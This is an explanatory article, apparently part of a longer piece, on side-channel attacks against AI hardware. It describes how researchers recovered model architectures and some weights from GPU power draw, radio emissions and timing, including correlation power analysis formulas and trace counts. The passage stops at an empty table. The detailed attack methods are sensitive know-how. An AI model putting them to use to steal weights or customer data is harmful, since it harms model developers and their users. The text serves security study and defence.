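# Side-channel leaks from AI hardware: what they reveal about companies' models and data, and how to study them responsibly

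## What AI hardware gives away, and what companies want to keep secret

A side channel is information that a system gives away unintentionally through the physical or timing effects of its operation. A computer's power draw, radio emissions, running time and pattern of memory reads all depend on what it is computing, and the same is true of the hardware that runs AI models. Suppose a company sells access to a closed model, one whose design and contents it does not publish. The model runs in the company's office on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models. Someone in the corridor outside with a radio receiver could record the GPU's emissions, which vary with its work, without a password or any access to the company's software or its customers' queries. Xiao, Feng and colleagues used such recordings in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026) to reconstruct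 the design of models running on consumer GPUs up to six metres away.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *Side-Channel Attack* describes leakage from "a physical cryptosystem" and lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions as the signals. The definition fits AI hardware well, apart from the word "cryptosystem", which reflects the field's first targets. Some surveys also count attacks that disturb a chip, for instance by manipulating its voltage, while others use the term only for pure observation. The narrower usage has a practical advantage because interference often leaves traces that a defender can find, while observation usually does not.

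A covert channel is a hidden path over which someone deliberately sends data, often using the same physical effects as a side channel. For example, a malicious program on an isolated machine could make the GPU alternate between busy and idle so that a nearby receiver picks up a coded message. Unlike a side channel, a covert channel requires a person or program on the inside to send the data.

Side channels also differ from ordinary break-ins. The research organisation RAND (2024) compiled 38 ways of stealing a model's weights. Most, such as exploiting unpatched software, stealing passwords and bribing employees, are familiar from other industries. RAND listed side channels separately, next to wiretaps. The 32 experts it interviewed largely agreed about how feasible the digital break-ins are, but disagreed widely about side channels.

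A paying customer can copy a model through its public interface, but a side-channel observer doesn't need that interface. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in order to train their own models on the answers. This kind of copying uses the output that the model is supposed to give. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) also distinguishes querying the interface from exploiting leakage from the physical implementation. The two methods can complement each other, because someone who already knows a model's design can train a better imitation.

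### The secrets

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its own stored numbers, adds up the products and hands the results to the next layer. For a single unit in a layer with three inputs, the calculation is

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's and b are numbers that the model learned in training, and f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Doing this for all units of a layer at once is a matrix multiplication, and large models spend most of their effort on it. The learned numbers are the weights. The architecture is the model's design: the number, types and sizes of its layers. A setting that fixes the shape of a layer, such as its width, goes by the name of hyperparameter in this literature. Running a finished model on an input is inference.

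Companies keep architectures secret because a good one takes research to find. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, points out that many closed models are modified versions of well-known designs. The secret is therefore often the modification. Knowing the architecture also helps an attacker who wants to fool a model. The attacker trains a stand-in with the same design, searches it for inputs that cause errors, such as a road sign with a few stickers on it, and tries those on the original. There is reason not to overrate this secret, however. RAND observes that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take out of the company, and that many employees need to know it. An attacker could therefore try to hire one of them instead of using a side channel.

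Weights are worth more because they are the product of all the computing power, data and research that went into a model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture and the means to run inference, and RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The thief can also ignore the developer's restrictions and monitoring, which is why RAND regards the weights of sufficiently capable models as a possible matter of national security. The computer scientist Adnan Siraj Rakin, writing in Computer Architecture Today in 2026, considers it practically impossible to recover a large model's true weights (exact extraction) and expects attackers to settle for a copy that behaves about as well (functional extraction).

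Many companies fine-tune an existing model, training it further on their own data, instead of training one from scratch. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) gives user behaviour and medical records as examples of such data and notes that the fine-tuned model can outperform publicly available ones. If the starting model is public, the changes made in fine-tuning are the only part of the weights the company can still keep secret. Those changes may also contain remnants of the data, particularly if the data set was small.

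Prompts and answers belong to the customers rather than to the AI company. They can include medical scans, faces from surveillance cameras or confidential contracts, and if they leak, the provider can lose its customers' trust and be fined. A language model stores intermediate results in a KV cache so it doesn't have to process the same text again. If several customers share a machine, prompts can also leak from this cache.

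Another secret is membership, meaning whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, finding out that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. Evidence of membership can also support a lawsuit over private or copyrighted material.

The kind and scale of a workload are the least specific secret and often the easiest to observe. A competitor might want to know whether a company has begun a large training run, or what type of model it is serving. Motta (2026), in a thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, identified models from how they competed for parts of a shared GPU. On a scale where 1 is perfect identification, scores ranged from 0.63 for models of similar structure to 0.96 for clearly different ones.

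### Why computation leaks

Chips are made of transistors, which are tiny switches. When a transistor switches, electric charge moves, which consumes power and produces electromagnetic radiation. The number of transistors that switch depends on both the operation and the data. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a processor that may switch more transistors when it adds 167 to 185 than when it adds 0 to 1.

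The effect is small, but it shows up in the average of many traces, which are recordings of a signal while the hardware runs. Kocher and colleagues recorded 4,000 traces from a smart card that was encrypting random messages, then sorted them by the value of a single bit computed during the encryption. On a scale from 0 to 255, the power reading when the card computed that bit averaged 116.9 if the bit was 1 and 121.9 if it was 0. Individual readings scattered by about 10 in either group, so one reading reveals hardly anything about the bit. But the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. With roughly 2,000 readings in each group, the uncertainty in the difference is about 0.3, so a gap of 5 is unmistakable. Engineers express the difficulty as a signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the useful signal relative to everything else in the recording. When the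 ratio is low, the observer needs more traces but can usually still find the signal.

Timing leaks information for other reasons. Programs skip unneeded steps, and they run faster when their data is already in a cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. Two programs on the same chip compete for caches, memory and arithmetic units, so delays in one can reveal something about the other. Memory traffic can leak information even when the data is encrypted, because the addresses may remain readable. The attack in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) uses only the addresses.

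On a GPU, a model's architecture is much easier to observe than its weights. Layers run one after another, so the signal changes when one ends and the next begins. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia and Xiao, 2021) shows that a three-dollar magnetic sensor can pick up this sequence. Within a layer, the GPU fetches weights from its own memory as it needs them and computes with thousands of parallel threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time. Many multiplications therefore happen at once, and the signal from any single weight is lost among the others.

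### From smart cards to neural networks

Governments knew about such leaks long before academics wrote about them. In 1943 an engineer at Bell Telephone noticed that an encrypting teletype produced readable spikes on an oscilloscope. The United States later ran a classified programme against unintended emissions, codenamed TEMPEST. The name now refers both to spying through such emissions and to protecting against it.

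The open literature on timing took shape with the cryptographer Paul Kocher. Ciphers such as RSA raise a known number to a secret power, and a simple program for this works through the secret bit by bit, with an extra multiplication wherever the bit is 1. Kocher, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), wrote the total time as

T = e + t₁ + t₂ + … + t_w

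with one term for each of the w bits and e for measurement error. An observer who knows the first few bits guesses the next one, calculates how long that step would have taken for each message and subtracts it from the measured total. After a correct guess the remaining times vary less from message to message; after a wrong one they vary more. With 250 measurements, the correct guess came out ahead in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, about 88 per cent, and the observer can notice a mistake because every later guess then fails to reduce the variation.

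Attacks based on power consumption followed soon after. In June 1998 Kocher (1998) announced that the new technique had worked on every smart card the team had tested. A year later Kocher, Jaffe and Jun reported in *Differential Power Analysis* (1999) that they had extracted keys from almost 50 products. Their approach and its later variants rely on a leakage model, an assumption about how the measured signal depends on the data being processed. A common one is that power rises with the number of 1s in a binary value. Correlation power analysis (CPA) uses such a model to rank guesses of a secret value by how well each predicts the measured signal. The method is effective because it can recover a secret in small pieces. A 128-bit key for the AES cipher has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to try, but it consists of 16 bytes with 256 possible values each. An observer who can test each byte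 separately needs at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses.

Researchers first applied these techniques to neural networks in about 2018. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) credits Hua and colleagues with the first such reverse engineering, which used memory and timing to study two image-recognition networks. It also credits Wei and colleagues with recovering an input image from the power consumption of a specialised chip. Both attacks depended on peculiarities of the hardware or the network. Batina and colleagues worked with ordinary microcontrollers, the small processors in household devices, and obtained both the architecture and the weights of a simple network.

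Weights, like a cryptographic key, are fixed numbers that the hardware combines with changing inputs. A key with one wrong bit is useless, but a weight that is off by a hundredth may do no harm, which makes the attacker's task easier. The task is harder in that a large language model has billions of weights, while a key has only a few hundred or a few thousand bits.

### Where the observer stands

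What an observer can learn depends mainly on their access. The easiest place to observe from is the network, where someone can record encrypted traffic between customers and a service. A co-tenant is another customer whose program runs on the same physical machine, as often happens in cloud computing. Other observers get physically near the machine by entering the building or renting the office next door. The machine's operator, typically a cloud provider and its staff, can measure almost anything about it. An AI company that rents its hardware must either trust the operator or rely on confidential computing, which is hardware protection meant to keep data secret even from the operator. Many models also run in cameras, cars and medical devices, and anyone who buys one of these can examine it in private for as long as they like.

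| Observer's position | Signals | Secrets in question |
|---|---|---|
| On the network | Size and timing of encrypted packets | Prompts and answers |
| Co-tenant | Delays in shared caches, memory and GPU units | Architecture, kind of workload, prompts, membership of the training data |
| Near the machine | Radio emissions, magnetic fields | Architecture, kind and scale of workload |
| Operating the machine | Power draw, memory traffic, timing of individual steps | Architecture, weights, prompts and answers, scale of workload |
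| In possession of the device | Power and emissions at the chip itself, memory addresses | Architecture, weights including fine-tuning changes, inputs |

The order is only approximate, because a co-tenant on the other side of the world can observe cache delays that a visitor in the corridor cannot.

Research covers these positions unevenly. Horváth and colleagues list 27 studies of physical attacks on neural networks from 2018 to early 2024. Only six concern GPUs, and none deals with a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Most of the rest examine microcontrollers and reprogrammable chips, which the experimenter had on the bench. The survey's general threat model also assumes the attacker has an identical device to practise on and the target has no countermeasures. These conditions make the results less worrying for a company that runs its models in a guarded data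 centre than for the maker of a smart camera. Every method for recovering weights in these studies needs the architecture, and either extracts it along the way or assumes it is already known.

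## Recovering a model's architecture from power and radio emissions

A model's architecture is easier to observe than its weights because it determines when the hardware is busy and for how long, while the weights affect only the numbers the hardware processes. A single trace from a cheap sensor can show the busy and idle periods. How close the sensor must be to the hardware has changed in recent years.

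### Why each layer leaves its own pattern

Image-recognition models do most of their computation in convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights (filters) across the image and multiply at every position. The activation function that follows performs one simple operation on each result and finishes much sooner. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, convolutions on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure, appear as repeating peaks in the signal, and a common activation function appears as a sharp spike. Counting the layers is harder on FPGAs, however, because they do much of the computation in parallel.

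The layers are easier to tell apart on a GPU because its cores are briefly idle between steps, which makes the current drop. Maia and Xiao found that these drops are visible to the naked eye, and that the signal depends on the type of operation and the size of the input but not on the values in the calculation. This is why one trace can be enough to recover an architecture, while Kocher and colleagues averaged thousands of traces to detect a single bit on a smart card.

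Radio emissions carry the same pattern further. Parts of a GPU, such as the memory clock and the voltage regulators, emit radio waves continuously. Each layer reads from and writes to memory in its own rhythm, and this activity makes the waves stronger or weaker. AM radio works the same way, with speech or music in place of memory traffic. In simplified form, Xiao and colleagues write the signal as

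s(t) = c(t) × m(t)

where c is the steady wave, m is the memory activity and s is what an antenna receives. Someone who can separate m from c has a rough log of the GPU's memory traffic. Manufacturers vary clock frequencies slightly to avoid disturbing other electronics, but this only spreads the emissions over a wider band and doesn't erase the pattern.

### From a trace to a design

The first step is to filter out noise from the surroundings and from other parts of the computer, and the second is to divide the trace into layers. Maia and Xiao's method and the ModelSpy system of Xiao and colleagues each use a neural network, trained on traces of known models, to label the trace moment by moment. The network also takes into account the moments before and after, since some steps usually follow others. Neighbouring moments with the same label form a layer. Matching the trace against a catalogue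 of complete models would work only for models in the catalogue, which can't cover every possibility. With just five types of layer, a network of 100 layers can take 5¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10⁷⁰.

Other networks then estimate each layer's hyperparameters. A larger layer usually takes longer to run, and so does the step after it, because it has more results to process.

These estimates contain errors, but the layers of a working model have to fit together, and this helps to correct them. For an ordinary convolution on an image w pixels wide, the width of the output is

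⌊(w + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1

where k is the filter's width, p is the border added on each side, s is the number of pixels the filter moves at a time, and the brackets mean rounding down. If w is 32, k is 3 and p is 1, the output is 32 pixels wide for s = 1 and 16 for s = 2, so an estimate of 20 must be wrong. Maia and Xiao look for the whole numbers x that satisfy all such rules and stay as close as possible to the first estimates x*, by minimising

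Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)²

Suppose one layer seems to produce 60 values per pixel and the next seems to accept 66. The two numbers must be equal, so if no other rule applies, the best compromise is 63, though the true number may well be 64. The check therefore produces a design that runs but may not match the victim's.

### From millimetres to metres

Maia and Xiao's study, first released in 2021, measured the magnetic field around the cable that powers the GPU. This field is clean but weakens with the square of the distance, so the sensor had to sit within millimetres of the cable. The method recovered the exact sequence of steps in 40 of 64 test networks and estimated the hyperparameters of convolutional layers with 96 to 97 per cent accuracy. Other researchers had picked up GPU emissions from further away but, according to Xiao and colleagues, could only recognise designs they had already recorded.

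For ModelSpy, Xiao and colleagues generated 2,820 designs with 2 to 152 layers. Some were variants of the well-known image-recognition networks AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, or of BERT, a well-known early transformer for analysing text. Others combined layers at random. They ran each design ten times on each of five consumer GPUs, for a total of 141,000 inference trials.

Only 26,000 of these trials involved radio recordings. In the other 115,000, the team logged memory activity from inside its own GPUs. Such logs are easy to collect, come with correct labels and resemble the radio signal closely enough for a first round of training. Adding this round raised accuracy on layers from 92.5 to 97.6 per cent. The team completed the training with half of the radio recordings and tested the system on the other half, which came from 260 designs it had not seen.

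| Test of ModelSpy | Layers correct (%) | Hyperparameters correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All five GPUs, 1 m | 97.6 | 94.0 |
| One GPU (RTX 3060 Ti), no wall | 97.1 | 88.4 |
| Same GPU, behind glass | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Same GPU, behind wood | 96.0 | 87.7 |
| Same GPU, behind concrete | 96.1 | 85.7 |
| Same GPU, 5 m | above 86.7 | 81.7 |
| Same GPU, 7 m | 42.3 | not stated |
| Trained on one GPU generation, tested on another | 70.5 | about 68 |

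Walls had little effect on accuracy, but it fell sharply between five and seven metres. Xiao and colleagues report a working range of six metres and mention a preliminary test with a larger antenna at more than ten metres.

The 97.6 per cent figure is calculated over moments in the trace rather than layers, so a long convolution counts for much more than a brief addition. ModelSpy also makes many of its mistakes on brief steps. A stricter measure is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the recovered sequence, divided by the length of the true sequence. ModelSpy averaged 0.14 on this measure, or about one correction for every seven layers. The result was 0.09 for variants of BERT and 0.20 for ResNet-101, a deep network with many branches.

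Maia and Xiao's method had an average error of 0.118 on their own test networks, so ModelSpy's advance is in range rather than precision. When Xiao and colleagues applied the older method to their radio recordings, its error was 0.49.

The decline on unfamiliar GPUs matters for a real attack. ModelSpy did better when trained and tested on GPUs of the same generation, averaging 85.5 and 91.6 per cent accuracy on layers for the two generations tested. Accuracy also fell when the software changed. A version trained on models running in PyTorch, a popular programming library, labelled only 66.9 per cent of layers correctly when the models ran in TensorFlow, a rival library. Training on both libraries raised this to 95.0 per cent. An attacker who doesn't know the target's set-up can therefore prepare for several, but this requires more data.

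Xiao and colleagues also rebuilt four image-recognition networks from their emissions and trained the copies on the same pictures as the originals. Each copy came within one percentage point of its original's accuracy. This shows that the recovered designs are usable, but it is weaker evidence that they are identical to the originals, because different designs can perform about equally well. In Maia and Xiao's version of this test, the copies of AlexNet scored about 85 per cent and the original 81.7. A thief would also usually have to find training data elsewhere, rather than using the victim's as these tests did.

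### Chips built for AI

Unlike general-purpose GPUs, Google's Edge TPU only runs small neural networks inside devices, and Google hasn't published its internal design. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, recovered the layers of models on this chip without training a neural network in advance. They ran candidate layers on the same type of chip and checked which one produced emissions most like the victim's.

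A layer's signal also depends on all the layers before it, because they determine the size of its input. There are about 5,500 possible settings for a single layer and therefore about 30 million for two. Kurian and colleagues avoid testing every combination by identifying the first layer, fixing it in their own test model and then trying all candidates for the second, and so on. A network of 28 layers then takes about 28 × 5,500 = 154,000 comparisons. At three hours per layer, that is three and a half days. The largest model in the study, with 242 layers, would take a month.

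Across 18 real models the average accuracy was 99.91 per cent, and 14 had no errors. A typical mistake was to recover 963 units in a layer that had 965. In 17 of the 18 models, however, the path of the data splits and rejoins. The emissions show that two paths meet, but not where the second one began. The score doesn't cover this step, because Kurian and colleagues assumed that an attacker would guess it correctly. They found a way to trace some of these connections, but it requires setting parts of the victim's model to zero.

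The attacker also needs a device for testing candidates and physical access to the chip while it is running. Those conditions are realistic for a product on sale. Mehmet Sencan, a security researcher at the nonprofit Atlas Computing, told Gizmodo that anyone running models on such devices, or on servers without physical protection, should assume that others can extract the architecture. In NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, co-author Aydin Aysu went further, speaking of recreating "the functional AI model, or a very close surrogate". The published experiments alone don't support that claim, because they recovered no weights.

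Dataflow accelerators are FPGA designs that give every layer its own circuit and run all the layers at once, each on a different input, so the trace no longer shows one layer after another. *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (Lomet, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) looked for how many calculations the hardware runs in parallel and whether its numbers have four or six bits, and didn't try to recover the layers. The results were correct 96.7 per cent of the time on average with a single power trace, and 99.96 per cent of the time with an average of four traces.

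The test was easy because it used eight versions of one small network for reading handwritten digits, and the attacker already knew the model and had a sensor on the same chip. These settings are still useful, because attacks on the weights of FPGA models are usually designed for an attacker who knows the settings.

### What the architecture is worth

Xiao and colleagues tested ModelSpy's usefulness mainly with adversarial examples, which are error-causing inputs that an attacker prepares on a stand-in model and then tries on the target. They compared stand-ins built from the recovered architecture with an ensemble of common designs, which an attacker might use without inside knowledge. Using the recovered architecture raised the success rate by about 23 percentage points on one set of images and 20 on another. Against a vision transformer, a transformer that classifies images, the success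 rate on the first set rose from 24 to 59 per cent. Stand-ins built from the target's exact architecture did no better against that model, and at most four points better against the others.

Much of this gain comes from knowing the model's family rather than its details. When the target was ResNet-101, a smaller ResNet-34 stand-in succeeded 56 per cent of the time on the first set, exactly as often as the one built from ModelSpy's reconstruction. An attacker who guessed that the target was a ResNet could have done as well without measuring any emissions. The correct design isn't always the best choice, either. In Maia and Xiao's experiments, examples prepared on a separately trained VGG-16 fooled the target VGG-16 in 74 per cent of cases, while examples from a ResNet-18 fooled it in 87 per cent. The side channel is therefore most useful against a target that is hard to guess, such as one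 from an unusual family.

Xiao and colleagues expect that knowing a model's architecture would also help an attacker copy the model through its public interface or find out whether someone's record was in its training data, but they didn't test either attack.

A thief who has only the architecture must still collect suitable data and pay for the training. Techniques used only during training, such as randomly switching off units to make a network more robust, can't be observed during inference.

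### How far the results carry over

All five GPUs in the ModelSpy experiments were consumer cards with 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory, running in an ordinary computer. At two bytes per weight, 16 gigabytes can hold at most 8 billion weights, a small language model by current standards. The experiments did not involve autonomous driving or national facilities, which AlphaGalileo's announcement, *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed*, gives as examples of infrastructure that needs protection. Offices, workshops and roadside equipment are more plausible targets than commercial data centres, where GPUs fill rows of metal cabinets and few strangers get within six metres of a particular one.

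The best evidence from data-centre hardware comes from *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), which used the power and temperature readings that an Nvidia A40 GPU reports about itself. Users can query these readings without an antenna or administrator rights. The readings arrive only a few times per second, too slowly to separate the layers of a typical image-recognition network, but larger transformers draw more power and heat the chip faster. From two-minute traces, a classifier picked the right number of attention heads (parallel units that relate words to one another) for all of its test traces from nine custom-built transformers. It also identified which family each of eight public language models belonged to, with an average accuracy of 89 per cent.

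The classifier can only choose from designs it has already recorded, so it can recognize a known architecture but cannot reconstruct an unknown one. This may reveal the full architecture when a company runs a public model, but it reveals much less about a secret design. Nvidia responded that operators should disable the readings in security-sensitive settings, such as confidential computing or GPUs divided among several customers.

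Large models usually run on several GPUs, each handling some of the layers or part of each layer. Maia and Xiao easily picked out one GPU among several, but only because their sensor was almost touching its cable. At a distance, the GPUs' signals overlap. Xiao and colleagues suggest separating them with several antennas but did not test this.

Batch size, the number of inputs the GPU processes together, also affects how much an observer can recover. Large batches keep all the cores busy and make each step longer and clearer. ModelSpy's tests used batches of 64 to 784 images, and Maia and Xiao recommend processing images one at a time as a defence. A car that analyses each camera frame as it arrives would give a remote observer much less information than these tests did. Kurian and colleagues succeeded with one input at a time, but their sensor was at the chip. ModelSpy does not need the batch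 size, which Maia and Xiao's method requires for estimating hyperparameters.

The designs used to test ModelSpy were not in its training data, but they came from the same families and random generator. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that ModelSpy performs poorly on layers and settings missing from its training, such as filters with an even width. This is a problem for an attacker because a company's original ideas are the most valuable part of its architecture and the least likely to be in the training data.

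The suggestion that the method extends to large language models has the least support. ModelSpy can recover the architecture of BERT, a transformer, but BERT is small and processes a text in one pass. For newer models, Xiao and colleagues show recordings labelled ChatGPT and Llama, each at most about a quarter of a second long, and argue that the layers are detectable, but they give no accuracy figures for either. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own servers, so the first recording presumably comes from a related model that anyone can download. *Kraken* (2026), which is mainly about weights, adds exploratory measurements of a language model, taken from a metre away through glass.

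Language models could be easier targets in one respect. Many of them repeat the same block dozens of times, so an observer would only have to analyse one block and count the repetitions. This regularity also means that much of the design comes down to a few numbers, such as the count and width of the blocks. But none of these studies has tried to recover those numbers from a model that is spread over many data-centre GPUs and serving many customers at once.

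## Recovering weights, and why it is hard

Someone who has worked out a model's architecture knows how many weights it has and where each one belongs, but not their values. The usual way to find the values is correlation power analysis (CPA), a method adapted from attacks on ciphers. Researchers have used it to recover individual weights from microcontrollers, FPGAs and GPUs. Nobody has yet used it to recover every layer of a realistic trained model, and a study from November 2026 explains why that is much harder.

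### Ranking guesses

The observer runs the model on many known inputs and records a trace for each. They then pick one unknown weight and go through the values it could have. For each guess they calculate the number the chip would have produced from each input, and a leakage model turns that number into a predicted signal. The predictions from the right guess should rise and fall with the recordings. Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely they do so:

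ρ = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here hᵢ is the prediction for input i, tᵢ is the measured signal, and a bar marks an average. A value of 1 means that the prediction and the signal rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The observer doesn't need to know how strong the signal from a single bit is, because scaling all the measurements up or down doesn't change the result.

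A chip can't add up all the products in a layer at once. It keeps a running sum in a register, a small store inside the processor, and updates it step by step:

z(i+1) = w(i)x(i) + z(i), starting from z(0) = 0

An observer who knows the input x(i) and the previous sum z(i) has only the weight w(i) left to guess. Guessing weights one at a time, like the bytes of an AES key, keeps the search manageable, since nine 16-bit weights take at most 9 × 65,536 = 589,824 guesses. However, each guess relies on the ones before it.

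Two leakage models are common. One uses the number of 1-bits in the new sum, called its Hamming weight (unrelated to a network's weights). The other uses the number of bits that change when the new sum replaces the old one, called the Hamming distance. If a register goes from 6 (0110 in binary) to 9 (1001), the Hamming weight stays at two, but the Hamming distance is four because all four bits change.

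Suppose the secret weight is 3, the inputs are 1 to 5, the running sum is still zero, and the signal is exactly the number of 1-bits in the product. The recordings are then 2, 2, 2, 2 and 4.

| Guess | Products | 1-bits | Correlation with the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1.00 |
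| 6 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1.00 |

Guess 3 matches the recordings better than guesses 1 and 2, which predict the same signal as each other for every input. They collide because doubling a whole number shifts its bits to the left without changing how many are 1s, and no number of further recordings would separate them. This collision does no harm because both guesses are wrong. The collision between 3 and 6 is worse because the observer can't tell the true weight, 3, from its double.

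A running sum can distinguish weights whose products have the same number of 1-bits, such as 3 and 6. If the register already holds 1, then for inputs 1 to 5 a weight of 3 produces the sums 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16, whose 1-bit counts are 1, 3, 2, 3 and 1. A weight of 6 produces 7, 13, 19, 25 and 31, whose counts are 3, 3, 3, 3 and 5. Later weights can therefore be easier to identify than the first, if the observer has recovered the earlier ones correctly.

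### From microcontrollers to GPUs

Batina and colleagues published their microcontroller attack in 2019 as *CSI NN*. A microcontroller does one multiplication at a time, slowly enough that each running sum appears at a separate point in the trace. The attack identified the activation functions by how long they took, counted the layers and units, and used correlation to find the weights. In a later summary, *SCA Strikes Back*, the team emphasised that the attack needs no training data, only known random inputs. According to the survey by Horváth and colleagues, it recovered seven bits of each 32-bit weight.

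Faster chips do many multiplications at the same moment. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the method in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*. They programmed an FPGA with an adjustable number of multiplying units, which received the same input but had different weights, and measured the power consumption of the whole chip. With one unit, about 20,000 traces were enough to find two 8-bit weights together. With about eight or more units, wrong guesses outscored all the correct ones, even with 100,000 traces. In a noise-free simulation, the limit was about 15 units. Extra traces don't remove this interference, because the units work on the same input and their signals rise and fall together. Instead, the observer has to get closer to the chip and record emissions from a small part of it.

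Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues were the first to recover weights from a GPU through a physical side channel, in *BarraCUDA* (2023, final version 2025). They attacked two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for robots and smart cameras, with 128 and 1,024 GPU cores. The attack required a known architecture and an identical board to practise on. The team also had to take apart Nvidia's compiled software to find the order in which it adds up the products, because an attacker can't use the running sum without knowing what goes into it.

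The older board stored each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, a format similar to scientific notation. The team reported using up to 20 million traces to recover 9,564 weights and biases from the first two convolutional layers of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network. Recording the traces took ten days, and calculating each weight took about six minutes. At that rate, a million weights would take one GPU more than eleven years, although the work is easy to divide among many machines.

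The newer board used 8-bit whole numbers. The attack needed only 300,000 traces on average and a day of recording, but it didn't get past the first layer. In that layer, the hardware added one product to the running sum at each step. In the second layer it added four, so an observer would have had to guess four weights at once, with about 4.3 billion (2³²) possible combinations instead of 256. Horvath and colleagues judged that they lacked the computing resources to recover a complete model, but that a well-funded company or state would have enough.

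*Kraken*, by many of the same researchers, turned to Tensor Cores, the parts of newer Nvidia GPUs that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Language models depend heavily on them. The extra parallelism would have drowned out the signal that BarraCUDA used, which came from a single thread. But a GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, and the threads in a group often multiply the same weight by different inputs at the same time. The new leakage model adds up their predicted signals:

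P = Σ HD(old sumⱼ, new sumⱼ), for j = 1 to 16

where HD is the number of changed bits and 16 is the number of sums that use the weight simultaneously. Parallel work on other weights is still noise, but parallel work on the same weight now strengthens the signal. The weight also comes up again at other moments, as its filter slides across the image, and the observer can combine several of these.

The test network had two layers and 8-bit weights. The attack recovered all 288 weights of the first layer (32 filters of nine weights each) with about 100,000 traces on average. That is a third of BarraCUDA's average for 8-bit weights on the same type of board, even though the GPU ran almost 50 per cent faster. In one example, combining three moments ranked the right value first after just over 10,000 traces.

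These results depend on being able to choose the inputs. Each sum contained four weights, each multiplied by an input, and the researchers set three of the four inputs to zero so that only one weight affected the sum. Someone who only watches a camera at work can't do this. Someone who types prompts into a language model can't either, because the model looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token, and the user can't set those numbers.

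In its measurements through glass, *Kraken* targeted Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, running on a consumer RTX 4090 card. The recordings clearly showed how many tokens the model had generated. For the weights, the researchers tried to recover the eighth number in each of three matrices in the first layer. They assumed that the first seven were already known, which left 5,106 candidates. After 2 million recordings, the true value ranked first for one matrix, fifth for the second and twelfth for the third.

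The experiment therefore identified one weight, using seven others, in a model with about a billion. Without those seven, the search could grow to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) combinations per weight. The observer would also have to hold part of the sum constant while varying the rest, which the fixed token lists prevent unless someone tampers with the chip, for example with a laser. *Kraken* describes the practical use of the distant attack as limited, but it does show that some information about the weights gets out of the computer's case.

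### Fine-tuned open models

When a company fine-tunes a public model, only its changes are secret, and these may be few. A popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition. For a matrix W of the original model, the fine-tuned version is

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a common choice of width, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A the reverse, so together they have 65,536 numbers, 0.4 per cent as many.

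*Kraken* presents this as the realistic scenario for stealing language-model weights, and the argument is sound but limited. Public models have a published architecture, so the attacker doesn't have to recover it first, and their unchanged weights help the attacker calculate the inputs to deeper layers. But at BarraCUDA's rate of five minutes per 8-bit weight, recovering 65,536 weights would take one GPU over seven months, and a model has many such matrices. Some companies also merge BA into W before they deploy the model, which slightly changes every number in W and means the small matrices never appear separately in the calculation. None of these studies tried to recover an actual fine-tuned addition, and *Kraken* targeted Llama's public weights.

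### What happens with perfect measurements

All these attacks recovered weights from the first layer or two. The researchers generally expected the rest to follow with more time and computing power. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) tested this expectation in a simulation where the observer sees exactly what the leakage model describes, with no noise, no interference from other threads and no uncertainty about timing. If the attack fails under these conditions, better equipment can't make it work. Three of the paper's eight authors had also worked on BarraCUDA and *Kraken*, so the criticism comes partly from the people who developed the attacks.

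The simulated attack has to work through the model as a real one would. It recovers the first weight, uses it to calculate the next running sum, and continues until the layer is complete. It then uses the recovered layer to calculate the inputs to the next layer. Earlier studies usually supplied the true values at each step, so a mistake in one weight couldn't affect the others.

The main target was a trained eight-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten categories with 84.45 per cent accuracy. Qaiss and colleagues also attacked two larger networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18. They counted an attack as successful when the copy matched the original's accuracy.

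| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
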